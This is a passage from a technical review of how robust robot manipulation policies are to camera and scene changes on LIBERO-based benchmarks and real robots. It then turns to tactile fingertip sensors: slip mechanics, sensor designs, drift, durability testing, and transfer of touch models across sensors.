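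As in sensor fusion, performance may drop partly because the model never trained with missing input. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in only 15.3% of runs when it loses the wrist view, but the version that Fei and colleagues tested with only a scene camera scores 95.3% on unchanged LIBERO. So one camera can be enough for these tasks if the policy has learned to work with one, and blanking out cameras at random during training might help here too.

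All three WAMs did worse than all three VLAs when a camera view was missing, even though WAMs predict what will happen next. In another test, LingBot-VA received one real image, then only its own predicted frames. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8% overall, and to 22% on the Long tasks, where errors had more time to build up.

*LIBERO-VPro* also includes 200 runs of π0.5 and LaWAM on two tasks with a real Franka arm. The models succeeded in 36 of 40 runs under normal conditions, but in one of 40 when the scene image was black and one of 40 when another object was in the target's place. When the scene image was one planning cycle old, they succeeded in 19 of 40 runs, ten of them by π0.5 on the shorter task.

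One result from the real robots fits the simulations less well. When the target disappeared from the scene camera's image but remained visible to the wrist camera, the robots succeeded in only three of 40 runs. In simulation, covering the target had little effect on performance. The policies on the real robots may have relied more on seeing the object, or an image without the object may be more misleading than one with a patch covering it.

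### How rankings change

So many models now score close to 100% on LIBERO that the test hardly separates them. Wang and colleagues ran six released models on LIBERO, on LIBERO-Plus without its language changes, and on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions but keeps their meaning.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0* | 98.1% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
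| UnifoLM-VLA-0* | 97.9% | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
| Cosmos Policy* | 97.6% | 80.5% | 70.5% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 70.7% | 51.2% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 71.3% |

(Wang and colleagues treat the results marked with an asterisk as provisional, because they have not fully confirmed that those runs followed the official procedure.)

The models' scores differ by up to 1.6 points on LIBERO, 14.6 on LIBERO-Plus and 31.1 on LIBERO-Para. π0.5 comes last on LIBERO but first on LIBERO-Plus, where the top LIBERO model comes fifth. These results show that a buyer can learn almost nothing from LIBERO scores about how well a model works when the camera is moved. There are too few models, and the gaps on LIBERO are too small, to show that high LIBERO scores predict fragility.

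All these tests use LIBERO's tasks and mostly policies fine-tuned on them. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five policies trained on DROID, a large set of real-robot demonstrations, without training them in the simulator. The eight tasks took place in 1,009 simulated indoor scenes with varied camera positions. They included picking objects out of clutter, packing them into a container and grasping a hot pan by its handle.

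No policy exceeded 30% on any task, although a planning program with full knowledge of each scene could solve them all. The best policy again depended on the task. DreamZero, a WAM, was best at picking objects out of clutter, with 18.0% to π0.5's 14.1%. At packing objects from a cluttered scene, π0.5 led with 12.1%, and DreamZero scored 7.0%.

Success fell by more than half when five or more other objects surrounded the target, mainly because the robot went for the wrong object. Guru and colleagues suspect the policies' shared training data is the cause. In a sample of 396 DROID demonstrations, only about 17% had four or more objects close to the target. They also found that three policies of different designs all succeeded in 38 of 1,000 scenes, compared with about 5.5 expected if their successes were independent. A gap in the shared data could explain this overlap, but so could some scenes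 being easier for any robot.

### Training on paired camera views

The obvious remedy for a moved camera is to train with many camera positions. Huang and colleagues went further by training π0.5 on pairs of images that show the same simulated moment from two positions. The objects and the arm are the same in both images, so the right movement is too, and their method adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the two views differ.

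Suppose the right value is 2. A network that predicts 1 from one view and 3 from the other has an average squared error of 1, and so does a network that predicts 3 from both. Ordinary training treats these mistakes as equally bad. With Huang and colleagues' settings, the penalty makes disagreement between the views count about 2.8 times as much, which raises the first network's error to about 2.8 and leaves the second's at 1. The penalty therefore pushes the network to predict the same movement from both views, while the ordinary error still pushes that movement towards the demonstrated one.

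Success on LIBERO-Plus's camera changes rose from 16.8% to 87.2%, but most of that came from the data.

| Training | Unchanged LIBERO | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| One camera position | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus's public data with varied cameras | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Paired views, ordinary training | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views with the new penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |

The paired images account for 63.0 of the 70.4 points gained, and the penalty accounts for the other 7.4. The smaller gain is reliable, since it appeared in all three training runs, but it depends on correct pairing. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to images of different moments, success fell to 25.8%.

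The starting figure of 16.8% overstates the problem for many robots, because Huang and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera to isolate the effect of the scene camera. When Wang and colleagues tested π0.5 on camera changes with a working wrist camera, it scored 70.6%.

The training views also came from the same range of positions as the test views. In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues left parts of that range out of training. The penalty still helped when the camera was farther around the table, farther away or more tilted than in training. But it did worse than ordinary training when the camera was higher than in training, and it also lowered success with the camera in its normal position.

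On a real robot, the method raised success from 48 to 67 of 90 runs with cameras in new positions. With cameras in familiar positions, the two methods were about equal, at 79 and 80 of 90. The penalty requires data from several synchronised cameras, which rules out most existing single-camera recordings.

### The newest LIBERO-Plus scores

Fei and colleagues tried the same basic remedy with more kinds of change. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in varied conditions, and its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The table compares the retrained model with newer models whose scores appear in *ΔWAM*.

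| Model | Trained on the changes | Moved camera | New starting pose | Layout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 55.6% | 21.7% | 68.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | Yes | 92.8% | 30.3% | 77.6% | 79.5% |
| Cosmos Policy | Apparently not | 75.8% | 63.3% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| π0.5 | Apparently not | 75.4% | 77.5% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| ΔWAM | Apparently not | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 87.8% |

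The varied training nearly solved the camera problem for OpenVLA-OFT but hardly improved its handling of new starting poses. π0.5 has a higher total score, apparently without training on such changes, so its score is better evidence of how it would handle unplanned changes. ΔWAM's developers fine-tuned it on "the official demonstrations", which probably means the unchanged LIBERO set.

ΔWAM's first place is doubtful. Its unweighted average across the seven kinds of change is 83.4%, below the 86.5% for π0.5. Its total of 87.8% could be higher because the total counts every variant equally, which gives more weight to kinds of change with more variants. But camera changes, one of ΔWAM's two weak points, make up 1,599 of the 10,030 variants. Its total could therefore reach 87.8% only if the benchmark contained very few layout changes, the model's other weak point.

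Scores for the same model also vary widely between evaluations. *ΔWAM* lists π0 at 13.8% on camera changes in the original evaluation and 61.0% in a rerun. It gives FastWAM 16.4% on the same changes, while Wang and colleagues measured 44.7%. These differences are larger than most gaps between competing designs, so the training run and test setup may matter as much as the choice between a VLA and a WAM.

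### Real robots and narrow training data

Trials on real robots give a more favourable picture. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran 4,284 tests of seven policies trained on robot demonstrations from DROID. The evaluators chose their own rooms, objects, camera positions and instructions, and did not know which policy they were testing. *RoboArena* lists the ability to work with diverse viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds as a primary strength of these policies.

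This is good evidence that not all VLAs simply replay memorized positions. The policies had not been trained on the evaluators' scenes, so they could not have memorized where the cup or the drawer was. The strongest policy, a version of π0, could also follow instructions such as putting a blue cup into a yellow bowl, although it still moved when told to do nothing.

But the evaluators changed many things at once, so the trials don't measure how much a moved camera or a darker room alone worsens performance. A policy that works from many viewpoints can still fail more often from some of them. According to a summary of the strongest policy's runs, which a language model drafted from the evaluators' comments, that policy performed worse in dim light and had trouble with small targets when something blocked the wrist camera. The policies also often failed at using tools, aligning objects precisely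 and completing tasks with several steps.

Much of the fragility on LIBERO therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of scenes. The clearest evidence is that Huang and colleagues gained 63 points by adding camera views without changing the model. The simulator is probably not the main cause, because the real Franka arm also failed when another object took the target's place. The policies controlling that arm had presumably also learned from demonstrations with little variety.

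Broader data does not remove every weakness. The policies in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* had also learned from DROID, yet they often chose the wrong object in clutter. Some of their failures may come from the change from real to simulated images, but Guru and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real success rates across the five policies. Policies that did better in simulation therefore tended to do better in reality, although all five may still have done worse in simulation than in reality.

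A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of a pretrained policy on the same number of demonstrations, one with the target always in the same area of the table and the other with the target's position varied across the whole table. Testers could then put a different object in that area and count how often each copy reaches for it.

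## How touch sensors work and wear out

When a robot's hand closes around an object, it hides the point of contact from the cameras, much as the patches did in the *LIBERO-VPro* tests. *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), an interview published by the British research agency ARIA with two robot developers it funds, gives the example of a medicine bottle. Cameras can locate the bottle, but once the fingers surround it, the cameras cannot directly sense whether it is secure, bending or about to slide.

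A touch sensor in a robot's fingertip can measure where an object touches it, how hard the object presses, and how strongly it pulls sideways. The sensor can also detect when part of the contact has started to slide while the object as a whole is still in place, which gives the robot a chance to tighten its grip.

### Why slip starts at the edge

A soft, rounded fingertip presses hardest at the centre of the contact and hardly at all at the rim. For an elastic ball on a flat plate, the pressure at a distance r from the centre is

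p(r) = p₀ √(1 − r²/a²),

where p₀ is the pressure at the centre and a is the radius of the contact. At each point, friction can resist a sideways stress of at most μp, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so this limit falls to zero at the rim. But if the whole contact stuck, a sideways pull would produce its greatest stress at the rim. The rim therefore slides first, and the sliding ring widens inwards as the pull grows. Engineers call this stage incipient slip.

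Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling, Simulation, and Application of Spatio-Temporal Characteristics Detection in Incipient Slip*, give the friction forces for this case. Adding them up over the contact shows what share of its area still sticks under a grip force N and a sideways pull T:

(1 − T/(μN))^(2/3).

Suppose a finger presses on a glass with 4 N and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, so friction can resist a sideways pull of up to 2 N. At a pull of 1 N, 63% of the contact area still sticks. At 1.8 N, 22% does, and at 2 N the glass slides.

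Human fingertips behave roughly this way. Delhaye, Lefèvre and Thonnard (2014), in *Dynamics of fingertip contact during the onset of tangential slip*, filmed four people's fingertips through a glass plate as a robot dragged the plate sideways. A ring of slip formed around a stuck centre, and the whole contact slid 90 to 980 milliseconds after the plate began to move. The share of the contact that was still stuck fell in a nearly straight line as the pull increased, whereas the formula predicts a curve. When the plate moved across the finger, slip started mainly near the fingertip's end instead of all around the rim. The formula can therefore guide what a sensor should look for, but it is a poor way to calculate the exact moment of slip.

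A robot can detect the ring of early slip in several ways. *Leveraging distributed contact force measurements for slip detection* (2021) compares the sideways force with the pressing force at each sensing point and counts the points that still stick. A sudden drop in that count often comes before full slip. Li and colleagues track how fast the skin stretches, because the stretch changes abruptly where a patch starts to slip. Their method works without knowing the friction in advance. Their gripper tightened when someone twisted the banana it was holding and when water slowly filled a plastic cup in its grip. The method fails with very slippery objects or very light grips, where the stretch is too small to detect, so it could have trouble with a wet glass.

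### What the main designs measure

All the common touch sensors have a soft part that deforms, and they measure a side effect of the deformation. *Tactile Robotics* (Luo, Lepora and colleagues, 2025) reviews these designs and concludes that none is best for every task.

| Design | What deforms | What the sensor measures | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera in gel | Clear gel with a reflective coating or printed dots | Images of the gel from inside | Fine detail | Bulky; much data to process; soft surface wears |
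| Magnetic | Soft skin with magnets in it | Magnetic field beneath the skin | Sensitive over a wide range of forces, including sideways ones | Disturbed by outside magnetic fields |
| Capacitive | Soft layer between two electrodes | Capacitance (how much charge the electrodes store at a given voltage) | Can cover large areas | Electrical noise; hysteresis |
| Resistive | Conductive film, fabric or rubber | Electrical resistance | Fast; little data | Often coarse; hysteresis; sensitive to temperature |

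In a capacitive sensor, capacitance is inversely proportional to the gap between the electrodes, so a press that narrows the gap from 1 mm to 0.9 mm raises the capacitance by 11%. A piezoelectric sensor produces a charge when pressed. The charge leaks away under steady pressure, so the sensor detects a tap well but a constant grip poorly.

Camera-based sensors give the most detail, but there is a trade-off between softness and detail. *TacEva* (Cong, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them, including ViTacTip, which has a soft dome 50 mm thick, and the GelSight Mini, a commercial sensor with a flatter, stiffer gel 4.25 mm thick. A neural network recognised the spacing of printed ridges to within 0.05 mm in 99.0% of presses with the GelSight Mini and 80.6% with ViTacTip, whose thick gel blurs small features.

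ViTacTip measured force more accurately, with an average error of 0.016 N in the pressing direction, compared with 0.027 N for a GelSight Mini without printed dots. But the testers limited the force on ViTacTip's dome to 0.7 N to avoid damaging it, while the GelSight could take 1.83 N from the same small probe. As a percentage of the force, ViTacTip's error was about twice as large. Adding dots to the GelSight's gel more than halved its error for sideways force, because the camera could track the surface as it shifted, but made it slightly worse at locating the contact.

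The cameras in these four sensors take 25 to 60 images a second. At 30 images a second, a camera would record about three images of the shortest slip that Delhaye and colleagues measured. Some resistive skins take 4,000 readings a second. Speed may matter less than this suggests, since the developers in ARIA's interview say that their resistive fingertip helped a robot hold melting ice without especially fast sampling. (How quickly the whole robot reacts depends on much more than the sensor.)

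Electrical touch sensors are better suited to covering large areas than camera-based ones. A camera needs some distance from the gel to focus, which mostly confines camera-based sensors to fingertips, whereas flexible capacitive arrays already cover robot arms and palms. Luo and colleagues suggest combining both types on one robot.

### How readings change with use

Soft materials respond slowly, and their response depends on their history. Under a constant force, the skin keeps sinking for a while and the reading rises, an effect called creep. If the fingers instead stop at a fixed opening, the skin gradually pushes back less, so the grip weakens without visible movement. This is called stress relaxation. Drift is a slow change in the reading while conditions stay constant. Temperature changes can alter both the skin's softness and its electrical properties.

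Hysteresis makes a touch sensor give different readings for the same force depending on whether the grip is tightening or loosening. *A Two-Stage Characterization Pipeline and Open-Source Framework for Reproducible Tactile Sensing* (Lo Preti, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap for each of two sensors on a rigid mount. The gap was about 6% of full output for an optical sensor and 49% for a resistive one, although the resistive figure varied a lot between trials. If that resistive sensor had a linear scale from 0 to 10 N, a single force could produce readings almost 5 N apart.

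A much smaller fault is enough to drop a glass. Suppose a kitchen robot holds a 300-gram glass between two fingers. The glass weighs about 3 N, and with μ = 0.5 each finger has to press with at least 3 N. The robot aims for 4 N to be safe. Its sensor outputs a voltage V, which the software converts into force with

F = (V − V₀)/k,

where V₀ is the baseline, the voltage with nothing touching the finger, and k is 0.05 volts per newton. The robot recorded a baseline of 1.00 V in the morning, but the skin has since warmed up and now gives 1.08 V when nothing touches it. The extra 0.08 V looks like 1.6 N of force. The fingers therefore stop closing when the software reports 4 N and the real force is 2.4 N, and the glass slides out. If the baseline had fallen by 0.08 V instead, the fingers would have pressed with 5.6 N, which a wine glass may survive and a paper cup will not.

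The robot can remove this error by recording a new baseline just before each grasp, while the hand is empty. It cannot do this while holding the glass, so creep during a long carry goes uncorrected. A new baseline also does not correct for changes in k as the material ages. Many rubbers are noticeably stiffer on the first press than on the tenth, so Lo Preti and colleagues press a new sensor several times before measuring.

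Camera-based touch sensors can produce poorer images as they wear. In *GelSlim*, Donlon, Dong and colleagues (2018) covered a gel with stretchy fabric and put it through more than 3,000 rough grasps. The fabric protected the gel, and fewer than 0.06% of the pixels went dead. But the images grew darker and the imprint of a test object fainter, especially after about 1,750 grasps, probably because of slight damage to the parts that guide the light. Software restored much of the signal by evening out the background and raising the contrast. These results come from a single prototype.

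### The MIT durability tests

The weak point of most camera-based fingertips is the thin coating on the outside of the gel. Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson (2026), in *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, replaced it with a clear polyurethane film 0.085 mm thick, bonded to soft silicone. They then used two methods to try to destroy this film and the replaceable skins of two commercial sensors, the GelSight Mini and DIGIT.

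In the sanding test, the fingertip pressed with about 2 N against a turning drum wrapped in fine sandpaper until the film visibly broke. In the pressing test, a probe 6 mm wide pushed into the fingertip 45 times a minute with 39 N, roughly the weight of a 4-kilogram object.

| Test | GelSight Mini | DIGIT | New fingertip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanding | Broke after 24 seconds | Broke after 30 seconds | Broke after about 3 hours |
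| Repeated pressing | Broke after about 35 minutes | Broke after about 25 minutes | Still usable after 5 to 8 days |

At the drum's speed, the GelSight skin broke after less than 8 metres of sandpaper and the new film after about 3.4 kilometres. Some other specimens of the new fingertip lasted closer to two hours. In the pressing test, all nine new fingertips were still usable when Cottrell and colleagues stopped, and the longest-running one had completed about 520,000 presses. All nine had a ring-shaped mark from the probe, and three had small blisters where the film had come away from the gel. The blisters grew slowly, so a maintenance crew would probably have time to replace the fingertip before it failed.

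A difference of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss, even though each commercial product had only one specimen in each test. Cottrell and colleagues say the tests do not predict how long the fingertip would last at work, because the tests were designed to speed up particular kinds of damage, not to imitate a job. For instance, the probe squeezed the gel almost flat and dragged it sideways by about a millimetre on every press, which a robot that handles cups would rarely do.

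In the sanding tests, doubling the force from 2 N to 4 N cut the new film's life from 180 minutes to 18, and coarser sandpaper at 2 N cut it to 31. If lifetime is that sensitive to force and surface, nobody can convert hours on a drum into months in a kitchen without measuring the forces and surfaces in that kitchen. A sharp knife or a hot pan could also ruin the fingertip in ways that neither test covers.

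The researchers judged whether the worn fingertip was "usable" by how clearly it showed a piece of textile and the solder balls on a chip. They did not report how accurately it measured force or slip after half a million presses. The version they tested lacks the printed dots that other versions use to estimate force.

### Protected and replaceable skins

In *PolyTouch*, Zhao, Kuppuswamy and colleagues (2025) used a test closer to household work. A robot gripped the handle of a fixed plastic spatula with 10 to 30 N of force and kept twisting and shifting its hand. One finger had a GelSight Mini sensor and the other had a PolyTouch sensor, whose sensing layer is clear acrylic mounting tape under a stretchy medical tape.

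| Skin | Time in the spatula test |
|---|---|
| GelSight Mini, first standard gel | 1.0 hour, then the gel came off |
| GelSight Mini, second standard gel | 3.3 hours, then paint loss |
| GelSight Mini with Zhao and colleagues' silicone | 25 hours |
| PolyTouch with acrylic tape | 35 hours without failure |

*PolyTouch* reports that its sensor lasts at least 20 times as long as commercial sensors. The test supports that figure in the comparison with the first gel, but shows a factor of at least 10.6 for the second. The third row suggests that much of the gain doesn't require a new finger, since changing only the silicone made the GelSight Mini last at least seven times as long. The acrylic tape springs back slowly after a contact, so a trace of the last object could remain in the next reading.

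The GelSight Mini lasted hours on the spatula and seconds on the sandpaper, so lifetimes from different tests are not comparable. Edward Adelson of MIT co-authored all three durability studies (*GelSlim*, *PolyTouch* and the 2026 paper), so the evidence for tougher skins comes largely from one group.

All skins wear out eventually, so developers also make them quick to replace. PolyTouch's gel slides out, and an inexperienced person can make a new one in under five minutes. The 2026 fingertip has a cartridge that snaps over the camera and lights, and a worker can change it with a plastic prying tool. Cottrell and colleagues say the new cartridge requires no recalibration. That is plausible for recognising shapes, but force estimates may need recalibration, since no two soft skins respond exactly the same way.

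### Proposals for standard tests

Cottrell and colleagues note that layered camera-based sensors have no widely accepted durability standard, and they offer their two tests as a starting point. Lo Preti and colleagues propose a broader scheme for sensors with simple electrical outputs. Its nine bench tests cover the basic response to a slow press, creep, stress relaxation, loading speed, vibration frequency, sideways forces, temperature and humidity, drift, and fatigue after many cycles. Laboratories would publish the results with a standard record of the equipment, mounting and conditions.

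A second stage repeats the measurements with the sensor installed in the robot, because the mounting can change the response. When Lo Preti and colleagues moved their resistive sensor from a rigid bench to a flexible plastic fingertip, its sensitivity fell to 44% of the original value. On a much softer silicone fingertip it rose to 136%, though that measurement narrowly missed their quality threshold. The light-based sensor's sensitivity changed by no more than 7% on either fingertip. If a robot used the resistive sensor's bench calibration on the plastic fingertip, it would read a 4 N force as less than 2 N and squeeze more than twice as hard as intended.

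The scheme leaves out camera-based sensors because their output is an image, and any force estimate depends on the software that interprets it. Laboratories can still test the gel alone for creep and fatigue. Cong and colleagues test the complete sensor, including its accuracy at different points on the surface and its repeatability over ten presses, but not its wear. Running their accuracy tests before and after several days of the MIT pressing test would show whether a fingertip that still produces clear images still measures force correctly.

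## Why touch models fail on a different sensor

A worker can replace a worn fingertip in minutes, but the program that interprets its readings stays the same. That program is often a neural network trained on the old fingertip. Even if the new fingertip is just as good a sensor, the network may misinterpret its readings because they differ from the training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

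### One contact, different data

When the three sensors in *TACTX* (Park, Bhadang and colleagues, 2026) touch the same object, the camera-based one outputs an image of about 150,000 numbers, the resistive one a grid of 192 pressures, and the magnetic one 15 numbers. A network built for one of these formats cannot take the others as input.

Two camera-based sensors can also produce very different images of the same object. *Cross-Sensor Touch Generation* (Rodriguez, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compares the GelSlim with the Soft Bubble, an air-filled membrane with a depth camera behind it. The Soft Bubble covers about 16 times the area but records only 2.4 pixels per millimetre, compared with the GelSlim's 23.7, so an edge that fills the GelSlim's image appears as a small, coarse mark in the Soft Bubble's.

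Even two sensors of the same model differ, because no factory makes two identical soft gels. In *DexSkin*, Wistreich, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a pair of DIGIT sensors to turn a pen upright in the gripper by pushing it against a cabinet. The policy succeeded in all 20 trials, but failed in all 20 after they swapped the gels between the left and right fingers. Subtracting an image of the untouched gel from each reading restored all 20 successes with the swapped gels, but only 15 with new ones.

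A network trained on one touch sensor learns the characteristics of that sensor along with those of the contact. Suppose a network learns to distinguish light touches of 1 N from firm ones of 3 N on the kitchen robot's sensor, which outputs 1.05 V for the first and 1.15 V for the second, by using a threshold of 1.10 V. A second unit outputs 1.08 V at rest, so a light touch produces 1.13 V and the network classifies it as firm. Training never penalised this rule because the resting voltage never varied. As with drift, subtracting the resting voltage would help, but it would not compensate for a unit whose voltage rises only half as much per newton.

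Lidar detectors learn the height of their sensor in the same way. A touch image has many more such cues, including the colour of the lights, the pattern of printed dots and the curve of the gel.

### An object classifier on six new sensors

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *BIDETA*, provide the clearest measurement of this failure. They used TVL, a network pretrained to link touch images with pictures and words, and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise 16 kinds of household object. The classifier was right 71.8% of the time on the DIGIT sensor that supplied the training data, but only 6.1% to 9.4% of the time on six other camera-based sensors, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

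A second network, Sparsh, had broader pretraining that included images from the GelSight Mini, and four of the six new sensors were GelSight Minis. Its average accuracy on the six was still only 6.9%, presumably because all the labelled examples came from the DIGIT.

The pretrained network's output still contained useful information about the objects. With 80 labelled contacts per object from each new sensor (10% of the available training data), a simple method that assigns each contact to the class with the most similar average output reached 44.6%. BIDETA, the method Liu and colleagues propose, reached 85.7% with the same number of labels and without changing the pretrained network.

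BIDETA first rescales the network's output to the average and spread of the new sensor's labelled contacts, which removes much of the sensor's own signature. It then fits a new classifier to those contacts. These steps alone give 76.1%. Next, it finds features that vary a lot between contacts with the same kind of object, which are poor evidence of what the object is, and reduces their weight. It uses the reweighted features to link each unlabelled contact to its closest neighbours, and repeatedly computes

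new prediction = (1 − r) × own prediction + r × neighbours' average,

where r is larger for contacts whose own prediction is uncertain. If a contact looks 55% like a mug and 45% like a bowl, its neighbours average 90% bowl, and r is 0.5, the result is 67.5% bowl.

The labels take work to collect, since 80 contacts for each of 16 objects means 1,280 labelled touches per sensor. With eight labelled contacts per object, accuracy was 62.2%. The method also classifies a whole batch of contacts at once and adjusts its predictions to match the proportions of objects in the labelled sample. The test batch had 3,200 contacts, with equal numbers for each object. A robot that has just touched one object has no such batch. In a kitchen where most objects are glasses, the adjustment could cause some glasses to be classified as other objects.

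### What other remedies need

The remedies differ mainly in what someone has to collect for each new sensor.

| Remedy | Data needed from the new sensor |
|---|---|
| Calibrate each unit | Its response to known pressures |
| Learn a shared representation | Grasps with the new sensor on one finger and a known sensor on the other |
| Translate the signal | Matching contacts on both sensors, or contacts with known shapes |
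| Pretrain on many sensors | Often a smaller set of labelled contacts |

Calibration is the least demanding way to make a touch model work on a new sensor. DexSkin is a capacitive skin with 60 sensing elements per finger. To match a new skin to an old one, Wistreich and colleagues put it in an airtight chamber and steadily raise the pressure to about 41 kilopascals, which presses on every element equally. They then fit a curve to each element's response. With these curves, the software can convert a reading from the new skin into a pressure, and that pressure into the reading the old skin would have given.

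They tested this on the pen task, without a camera. After the robot had turned the pen upright, a person turned it back, and the robot had to detect the change and turn the pen upright again.

| DexSkin sensors | First turn | Recovery after disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Left and right swapped | 17/20 | 12/20 |
| Swapped and calibrated | 18/20 | 16/20 |
| Replaced | 13/20 | 5/20 |
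| Replaced and calibrated | 18/20 | 14/20 |

Calibration regained nine of the 15 recoveries lost with the replacement pair. Wistreich and colleagues report results for only one replacement pair, so others may do better or worse. The method also requires the old and new skins to have corresponding elements, so it can't be used when a camera-based fingertip replaces a capacitive skin.

TactX can connect such different designs. Park and colleagues used three sensors, mounting a different one on each of a gripper's two fingers, and recorded 2,670 grasps of ten objects, all symmetrical so that both fingers felt the same shape. A separate network for each sensor compresses its readings into 16 numbers. Training makes the two sets of numbers from one grasp more alike and those from different grasps less alike. It also requires both sensors' readings to be reconstructed from either set, so that the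 networks keep the details of the contact. When training didn't make the sets from one grasp more alike, a simple classifier could identify which sensor had produced a set 67.5% of the time. With the full method this fell to 47.5%, still above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

A policy that takes these 16 numbers as input can run on a different sensor without retraining. Averaged over six sensor changes and five task settings, these policies succeeded in 45.9% of trials, compared with 27.5% for policies that used only cameras. The touch policies did much better on the sensor they were trained with.

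| Policy input | Same sensor | Different sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 62.7% | 27.5% |
| Cameras and shared representation | 80.7% | 45.9% |
| Cameras and raw touch readings | 84.6% | Not tested |

The camera-only policy uses no touch data, yet it lost 35 points when the touch sensor changed. Changing the sensor also changes the finger's shape, softness and grip. Park and colleagues covered the sensors in black to make them look alike, so appearance probably explains only part of the loss. The shared representation kept touch's advantage almost unchanged at about 18 points, but it could not make the new finger grip like the old one.

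In the same experiment, Park and colleagues trained an object classifier on one sensor's 16 numbers and tested it on another's, and accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 56.2%. But a classifier only has to label the object, whereas a robot has to act on each reading with a finger that may slip where the old one held. High recognition accuracy on a new sensor, such as BIDETA's, is therefore weak evidence that a robot could use that sensor to insert a plug.

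### Translation and pretraining on many sensors

Translation converts the new sensor's signal into the kind the existing software was built for. Rodriguez and colleagues tried two methods. The first used a network trained on matching contacts from both sensors to generate a Soft Bubble image from a GelSlim image. The second estimates the shape pressed into the source sensor, then generates the image that shape would produce on the target sensor. It does not need matching contacts, and adding the DIGIT sensor took only about a tenth as much data.

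Translating through shape is less accurate than translating directly. When Rodriguez and colleagues used the generated Soft Bubble images to locate a held object, the errors were 0.9 mm and 1.9 degrees with direct translation, but 3.2 mm and 11.5 degrees through shape. The direct method completed between 10 and 21 of 30 attempts on each of four insertion tasks. The shape method was good enough for a simpler task, in which a policy trained on a GelSlim rolled a marble to the centre of the sensor. The policy succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with translated DIGIT images, compared with 20 of 20 with real GelSlim images.

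Both methods work only if the two sensors measure enough of the same contact. The GelSlim is much smaller than the Soft Bubble, so the network has to fill in whatever lies beyond the GelSlim's edge without data from that area.

Developers can also pretrain one network on many sensors instead of connecting two particular ones. In *AnyTouch 2*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on nine datasets from camera-based touch sensors. It learned to fill in hidden parts of touch videos, match contacts with the same object across sensors, and predict forces. On a DIGIT sensor, its typical force error with probes absent from the training data was 0.89 N, compared with 1.71 N for the best earlier method retrained on the same data. It also beat its competitors on four tasks with real robots. The tests used common sensors that probably also appear in the training data, so they show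 that one network can work with several known sensors but not whether it would work with a new one.

In *TaF-Foundation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use force as the common reference between sensors. They pressed, slid and rolled objects on 24 sensors, including magnetic and pressure-sensing ones, while an instrument recorded the force and torque in all three directions. They collected over 100 million sensor readings, each paired with a force and torque measurement. Two readings taken under the same load should get similar representations, so no two sensors had to touch the same object at the same time.

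On four real tasks, policies with this representation succeeded in 37 of 80 trials, and policies with AnyTouch 2's in 19 of 80. Only the board-cleaning task used a sensor that Jiang and colleagues had left out of the pretraining, and there the policies succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, against 8 of 20 with AnyTouch 2's representation. Labelled force measurements from that sensor were still needed to train a small input module. The policies also learned from 100 demonstrations per task, apparently recorded with the same sensors as in the test. The experiment therefore shows that a pretrained representation helps a robot learn a task with a new sensor, but not that a finished policy still works when the sensor changes, which is what Park and colleagues tested.

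A network can also rank touches well but measure force poorly. On the 21 sensors used in pretraining, TaF-Foundation's typical force error from a single reading was 2.3 N. That is respectable on average for data that included forces of up to 90 N, but it is more than half of the 4 N the kitchen robot uses to hold its glass.

### Simulated touch

A simulated fingertip is in effect another sensor. Developers want to use simulated fingertips because a policy can practise in thousands of scenes at once without wearing out any gel. But simulating soft gel accurately takes a lot of computing, and faster methods often get its sideways stretching wrong.

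*Tac2Real* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the soft gel of a GelSight Mini across many graphics processors. It gives the policy only the movements of 63 dots printed on the gel and doesn't simulate the camera image. The dots' movements vary more clearly with the type of contact than the image does, and using them avoids errors in simulated lighting.

They then reduce the remaining gap in four steps. First, they adjust the controllers of the simulated and real arms until both follow nearly the same path, which cuts the average mismatch from 11.1 mm to 2.5 mm. They press, slide and twist four shapes on a real gel and fit the simulated gel's properties to the results. They tune friction and contact stiffness using contacts from the task itself, such as a peg pushed against the edge of a hole. Finally, they randomly vary friction, positions and sensor noise during training.

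In the test, a robot had to push an 8 mm peg into a hole without a camera or knowledge of the angle at which its gripper held the peg. Yan and colleagues trained policies with their own simulator, with two others (TacSL and Tacchi), and without touch.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tac2Real | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| TacSL | 78.9% | 15.0% |
| Tacchi | 17.3% | 8.3% |
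| No touch | 16.8% | 6.7% |

TacSL's policy did slightly better than Tac2Real's in simulation but failed on the real robot, so success in simulation did not predict which policy would work. Tac2Real's policy scored higher on the robot than in simulation, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the peg was tilted by at most 15 degrees on the robot and by up to 35 in simulation. TacSL calculates forces from how far rigid shapes overlap, and its simulated dots moved quite differently from those on a real gel.

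The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TacSL, because Yan and colleagues set up both simulators and designed the calibration around their own. But their simulator also did badly without careful calibration. Its success rate on real robots fell to 25.0% without the tuning on contacts from the task, to 53.3% without the controller adjustment, and to 76.7% without the random variation. The evidence for real robots comes from 60 trials of a single task.

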